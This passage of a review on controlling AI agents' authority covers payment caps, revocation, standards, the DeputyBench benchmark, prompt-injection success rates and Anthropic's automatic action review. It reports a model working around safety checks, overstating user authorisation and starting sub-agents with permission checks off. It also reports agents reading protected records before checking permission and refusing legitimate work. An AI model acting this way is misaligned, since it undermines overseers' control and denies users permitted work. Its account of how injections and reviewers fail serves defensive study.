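2. Each delegation states what it allows, for what purpose and for how long.
3. Authority never grows as it passes from one agent to the next.
4. Limits cover the combined effect of an agent's actions, not just each action separately.
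5. Authority ends when the task ends or someone withdraws it.
6. A control outside the model checks each action before it takes effect.
7. The audit log resists tampering and shows who authorised each action.

They rated ten families of controls against this list. At least one family substantially covered each requirement except the limit on combined effects. Nothing in the literature they reviewed more than partly addressed that limit.

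The payment agent has a limit of 10,000 euros per payment and makes forty payments a day. If a fraudster misdirected all forty at 9,000 euros each, each payment would be within the limit, but the company would lose 360,000 euros in a day. A daily cap of 50,000 euros would stop the agent after five payments, or 45,000 euros, because a sixth would exceed the cap.

A cap also restricts legitimate work. Under this one, forty payments could average at most 1,250 euros. A fraudster could still take 45,000 euros every day until someone noticed.

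The cap has to count payments that are still in progress. Suppose the agent has spent 41,000 euros of a 50,000 cap and two requests for 9,000 arrive at the same moment. Either payment alone would fit under the cap, so a simple check would approve both and the total would reach 59,000. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, proposes reserving the money for each payment before approving it. Reserving the first 9,000 would use up the cap, leaving nothing for the second request.

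Money is the easy case because amounts can be added up. Surapani and colleagues are more concerned with information. An assistant that can read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that no single source reveals. Nobody has a comparable way to add up what an agent could infer.

Muruaga partly closes this gap with a system that checks each action against those the agent has already taken in the same session. It can, for example, let an agent read confidential documents or send external email, but not both. Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the results didn't depend on whether a model could be deceived. On AgentDojo, the system reduced the share of data thefts that succeeded to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of task. The share of ordinary tasks the agent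 completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

The guarantee holds only if someone has listed every dangerous combination, and the design assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions. The design also cannot ban the payment agent from reading outsiders' email and then sending money, because that is the agent's job.

### Withdrawing permission during a task

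A person who gives an agent authority may need to take it back before the work is finished. Suppose the purchasing officer reports at 10:00 that their account has been stolen, and the payment agent already has a payment queued for 10:05. Cancelling the officer's access will not stop the payment if the system checked permission only when the request arrived. To stop it, the system has to check permission again when it makes the payment.

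*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several ways authority can persist after it is withdrawn. A helper agent may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan. A stored copy of a document may remain available after the agent has lost access to the original. An agent may also retry an action because it never learned whether the first attempt worked, which in this case could mean paying a supplier twice.

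Short-lived tokens reduce the problem but don't solve it, because they expire at a set time rather than when the task changes. Surapani and colleagues suggest a test in which an agent has permission to search a database for an hour, the user withdraws that permission after 45 minutes, and the agent tries another search at minute 50. The system should refuse the search even if the agent has kept a copy of its credentials. It is harder to decide what should happen to a search already running at minute 45. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw authority from everything that depends on a cancelled task.

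### The state of standards

Companies can buy or build parts of these controls now, but no standard covers them all. When Surapani and colleagues checked on 16 August 2026, OAuth 2.0 and token exchange were finished standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules. OAuth 2.1, an update, was still a draft.

The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, already builds on that draft. Its revision of 28 July 2026 requires an agent's software to specify which server a token is for, which makes a stolen token harder to use elsewhere. It also lets an agent start with few permissions and request more when an action needs them. But it covers only the connection between the agent's software and the tool's server, so it does not carry the user's task along a chain of agents or make sure that their authority narrows.

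*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the broadest IETF draft on the subject, covers identity, delegation, time limits and audit, but not limits on combined actions. It was an individual proposal that no IETF working group had adopted. NIST, through its project on agent identity, has asked for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

Commercial products have similar gaps. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, checks permissions on every call, and the log can attribute the call to the agent's account. But according to the review, the credential does not identify the person the agent is working for. An agent that helps another also uses permissions its administrators set in advance, rather than a narrower share of the user's authority.

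### Can rules cope with open-ended work?

People use agents partly to avoid planning every step. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, and that two routes to the same goal may need different permissions. On this view, rules written in advance will be either too loose to stop attacks or too strict for the agent to finish its work. The number of tasks that agents failed to complete under CaMeL lends this objection some support.

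The usual reply is that rules can limit a plan's consequences without predicting the plan. A company can let an agent read and draft freely within one project, and set exact conditions only for actions that move money, send data outside the company or delete things. Ibrahim and Li think it is infeasible to list every permitted action, so they would limit which resources an agent can reach, and would reuse the company's existing rules for staff. An agent could then edit proposals but not budgets, whatever steps it took. Progent's results suggest that rules can start narrow and widen as the task develops, with few requests for approval.

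This reply is convincing for the payment agent, which does much the same work every day and has one obviously dangerous power. It is less convincing for a coding agent, because a harmless-looking command can have effects that no rule covers. A model or a person also has to approve each expansion of the agent's permissions. The text that deceived the agent might also deceive the model, and a person might approve the request without reading it.

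### The three payments under these controls

When the fraudster emails the agent directly, giving the agent a separate identity only improves the record of its actions. Narrowing the authority delegated to the agent does not help unless the task specifies account numbers. A Progent rule that allows payments only to account numbers in the supplier records stops the payment. CaMeL also stops it if the program takes the number from the supplier's record or a rule rejects numbers that came from outsiders.

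The purchasing officer's stolen account is a harder test, because Progent and CaMeL assume the user is honest. If the fraudster types the new account number into the request, CaMeL treats it as the officer's own instruction. Delegation is more useful here. The officer is allowed to ask the agent to pay invoices but has no authority to change a supplier's bank details, so the agent should not gain that authority by acting for the officer. This works only if the company limits the officer's right to paying invoices to the account on file, because a general right to request payments would let the fraud through.

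In the variant without an attacker, a rule about the account number again blocks the payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier. Separating the two models would not be enough here, because the planning model might take the number from the email without anyone manipulating it. Only a check outside the model would prevent that.

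## Can the agent's own judgement, or a person's approval, be relied on?

Software rules can't settle every case, because a rule may depend on a fact that no program checks, and someone has to decide when an agent asks for wider permissions. In these cases, companies rely on the agent's own judgement or on a person's approval, and neither is reliable enough to be the only safeguard on a powerful action. In tests from 2026, the best agents handled permissions correctly in about three out of five pairs of cases. People who had to approve an agent's commands stopped only about one dangerous command in seven.

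### Can an agent tell what a user is entitled to?

An agent with broader access than its user can become a confused deputy. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a user isn't entitled to what they ask for. It puts an agent in a simulated company with ordinary business tools and gives it a request from an employee or customer. Each task has two versions, or "worlds", with the same request, but a difference in the company's records makes the request allowed in one and forbidden in the other.

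In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may open the recipient's confidential bank details only if the recipient has passed verification. The agent should open the details and pay in the allowed world, where the recipient has passed, but refuse without opening them in the forbidden world, where the recipient has failed.

An agent passes a pair only if it completes the work in the allowed world and does no harm in either world. An agent that refuses everything or obeys everything therefore fails. Ordinary software calculates the score from the log of the agent's actions and the final state of the company's systems, so an earlier violation still counts even if the agent politely refuses at the end.

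The main set has 100 tasks, including ones on payment fraud, privacy and callers who claim authority over someone else's account. In 98 of them, the agent starts with the same information in both worlds and can tell the worlds apart only by looking things up.

Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 59.8% of pairs and Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, a statistical tie. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.3%, and the weakest model passed 10.3%. Four of the 11 scored below the roughly 25% expected from a system that guessed at random whether each request was allowed and made no other mistakes.

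### Reading too early or refusing too often

The agents seldom made the wrong decision once they had the facts. Of the 1,115 violations in forbidden worlds, 78.3% were reads of protected records before the agent had checked whether it was allowed to read them. About four in five of these early reads came at the agent's first step. Another 12.4% of the violations were unverified writes, such as payments or disclosures that the agent made before it had enough evidence. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions that the agent made with enough evidence.

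The two leading models reached almost the same score in opposite ways:

| | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 10.3% | 72.2% |
| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 94.8% | 50.9% |
| Forbidden worlds where it only read too much | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| Forbidden worlds where it did more serious harm | 0% | 2.0% |
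| Allowed requests it refused or put off | 7.3% | 31.8% |

Neon often opened the protected record before or while looking up the policy. It then refused the forbidden action every time, but by then it had already read the record. Astra usually read the policy first, but it often stopped before reaching the record that would have shown the request was allowed, so it refused legitimate work.

Early reads matter more to some companies than to others. Zhao and Lin count an early read as a violation because nobody can undo it. If they had ignored such reads, Neon would have scored 92.7% and Astra 64.8%. A company that mainly fears wrong payments might prefer Neon, while one that holds medical records might prefer Astra. Early reads also create a risk of leaks, since EchoLeak showed that an outsider can sometimes extract what an assistant has retrieved.

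Some models did things much worse than reading too early. Two Doubao-Seed models, from the Chinese company ByteDance, took seriously harmful actions in about a third of forbidden worlds.

### Telling the agent what to check

Zhao and Lin then ran a smaller experiment to find out why agents read too early. They wrote 24 new tasks and finalised them before running any model. Half the tasks restricted only actions, and all four models tested passed every pair. The other half restricted reading, and success ranged from 30.6% for Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro to 86.1% for Astra.

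The researchers next added a checklist of about sixty words to the request. It named the policy that applied and the conditions the agent had to confirm, without indicating whether those conditions were met. The success rate on tasks that restricted reading rose to between 97.2% and 100% for all four models. The models could already find the facts and apply the rule, but they often identified a record as restricted only after opening it.

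This suggests that designers should show the agent the conditions for opening a record before it opens one, and make it look up the relevant policy before it does anything else. A company could also tell its payment agent to confirm any new bank account number with the clerk. But whoever writes such instructions has to know which checks a task needs, and the agents had trouble identifying those checks. Zhao and Lin did not test a general instruction to check permission first.

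The experiment was also small. Across all 24 tasks, only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons.

Zhao and Lin used earlier model results to choose the 100 main tasks, and replaced five after seeing results, so the headline score of 59.8% reflects a deliberately difficult set of tasks rather than ordinary office work. Neon would have been well ahead on a set with fewer restricted records.

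DeputyBench also leaves out injected instructions. It treats the company's records as trustworthy, and the risk comes from the person making the request. It is therefore closest to the variant in which a fraudster has taken over the purchasing officer's account.

An agent in that position has to doubt what an apparently legitimate user tells it, and newer models aren't always better at this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5 did.

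### How often do models follow a stranger's instructions?

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot, but an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

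If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some attacks failed however often the attacker repeated them. But an attacker who could keep trying would still have succeeded more than half the time.

More recent results are much better. The table combines two sets of results. The first is Gray Swan figures that The Decoder took from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the second, a July 2026 test by another company, Trajectory Labs. In that test, "automatic review" means that software checked the agent's actions before they ran.

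| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with automatic review | Trajectory Labs, share of 720 attempts | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, without it | Trajectory Labs, average share of attempts | 0.09% |
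| GPT-5.6 Sol, with automatic review | Trajectory Labs, share of 720 attempts | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without it | Trajectory Labs, share of 720 attempts | 19.03% |

The two tests measure different things. Gray Swan's rate combines an attacker's results over 15 attempts, while Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted every attempt separately.

Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory Labs test, which compares its products with those of a competitor, OpenAI. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so none of the models in the table faced an attacker adapting to it. As Peters-Gill and colleagues warned, attackers who do adapt have had more success.

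Newer models appear to be at least as resistant. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1, released in September, its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure for the model. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded.

An attack success rate of 2% may be low enough for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can send 10,000 euros without approval. The payment agent reads suppliers' email all day, so a fraudster can easily keep trying. Anthropic also points out that the same malicious email, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that summarises it.

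### What people approve

An approval step holds an action until a person allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 the company reported a figure of 97%.

That alone doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

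People asked to approve commands stopped about 17% of the dangerous ones early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic review stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a company's engineers would, so people may do better at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic review works better than manual approval. Even so, these factors are unlikely to fully explain such a low result when the danger was visible in the request.

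A person who approves actions after an automatic review may add very little. The automatic review alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it would have allowed, so 110 commands, about one in ten of the total, would have got past both.

Many people avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off Claude Code's permission checks at some point or told it to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore end up with less of it than one that requires it only for a few important actions.

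### Does the approver see enough to judge?

The testers could see the dangerous command, but in many real cases the request looks normal and the danger is in something the approver can't see. For example, people merged 45 of the malicious axios updates that bots had proposed, each of which would have looked like a routine new version of a familiar component.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment over 5,000 euros. The manager sees a known supplier, an overdue invoice and a request for 8,000 euros, and approves the payment. The request would be more useful if it also showed that the bank account number differs from the one on record for the supplier, that the new number came from an email received that morning, and that nobody has phoned the supplier to check.

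If the company sends the approval request to whoever gave the agent the task, a fraudster who controls a purchasing officer's account can ask the agent to make a payment and then approve it. Approval protects against a stolen account only when it comes from someone else, preferably on a different device.

People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted a different design, not because they saw a danger. But the difference suggests that people engage more when they get fewer requests and can judge the work as a whole. Approving a plan still doesn't protect against an instruction the agent reads later, unless something checks that the agent keeps to the plan.

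### Automatic review before an action runs

Anthropic's replacement for constant human approval is "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. The company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

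Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. A scanner checks the files, web pages and other material the agent reads. If something looks like a prompt injection, the scanner adds a warning for the agent.
2. The software allows low-risk actions without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the current project.
3. A model makes a quick yes-or-no check of every other action, and blocks it if in doubt.
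4. If the quick check flags an action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks a person.

The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also leaves out the material the agent has read, where an attacker's text would appear. An email that deceives the agent therefore can't deceive the reviewer directly, even though both models may come from Anthropic.

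With this design, however, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. If the payment agent used it, the reviewer would see the account number in the proposed payment, but not the supplier's record or the fraudster's email. It might block the payment because no user had mentioned the number, but it would have the same reason to block a correct payment. The account-number rule would be better at telling the two apart.

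Auto mode also guards against problems like the "boundary laundering" that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. It reviews a task when one agent hands it to another, then reviews the second agent's actions when that agent returns the results.

### How often is the automatic review wrong?

In early tests, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using. The share of harmful actions it missed varied with the test:

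| Harmful actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases where an agent exceeded its user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to everyday mistakes and recklessness, because those cases came from real work. It is also the least precise, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

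The quick check alone missed 6.6% of these cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second check removed most of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because people tend to turn off protection that constantly interrupts them.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This resembles the problem in DeputyBench, since an agent or a reviewer can understand an action and still misjudge who has authorised it. Anthropic tried to correct this by revising the instructions, but found no change that helped more than it harmed.

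Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the reviewer after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then retested it, partly on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%, but the improved version missed about 2% of the unseen attacks that the old one had caught.

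Anthropic also compared real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

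An agent may also try to get around the review. While monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in each one the model was trying to finish its assigned task. These cases are a good reason to keep the controls where the agent can't change them.

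### What does an approval settle about responsibility?

An approval record shows who allowed an action and when. It tells investigators whom to ask and can help a company show that it followed its own procedure. The record doesn't show that the person understood the action or had the authority to allow it. For example, a payment to an unverified account would not be legitimate just because the purchasing officer approved it.

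Sure (2026) proposes *CAGE-1*, a framework for evaluating companies' agents, and observes that responsibility can become unclear among the user, the business owner, the technical teams and the model's provider. Sure also distinguishes records from control, since a company can have complete records of human review and still let an improper action take effect. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a payment of $75,000, but the system must hold it until the required approval arrives. The framework has no test results behind it, but the distinction is useful because an approval can't prevent an improper payment if it arrives after the payment or if the agent can bypass it.

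An approval is also weak evidence that the person had a fair chance to notice the problem. If a company sends an employee hundreds of requests a day, and testers in a similar position stopped about 5% of dangerous commands, it is hard to put all the blame on the employee for approving a dangerous one. The people who designed the process chose how many requests to send and what information to include.

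With automatic review, there may be no individual approver. Responsibility then depends more on who turned the review on, which actions they let it decide and whether they knew how often it was wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
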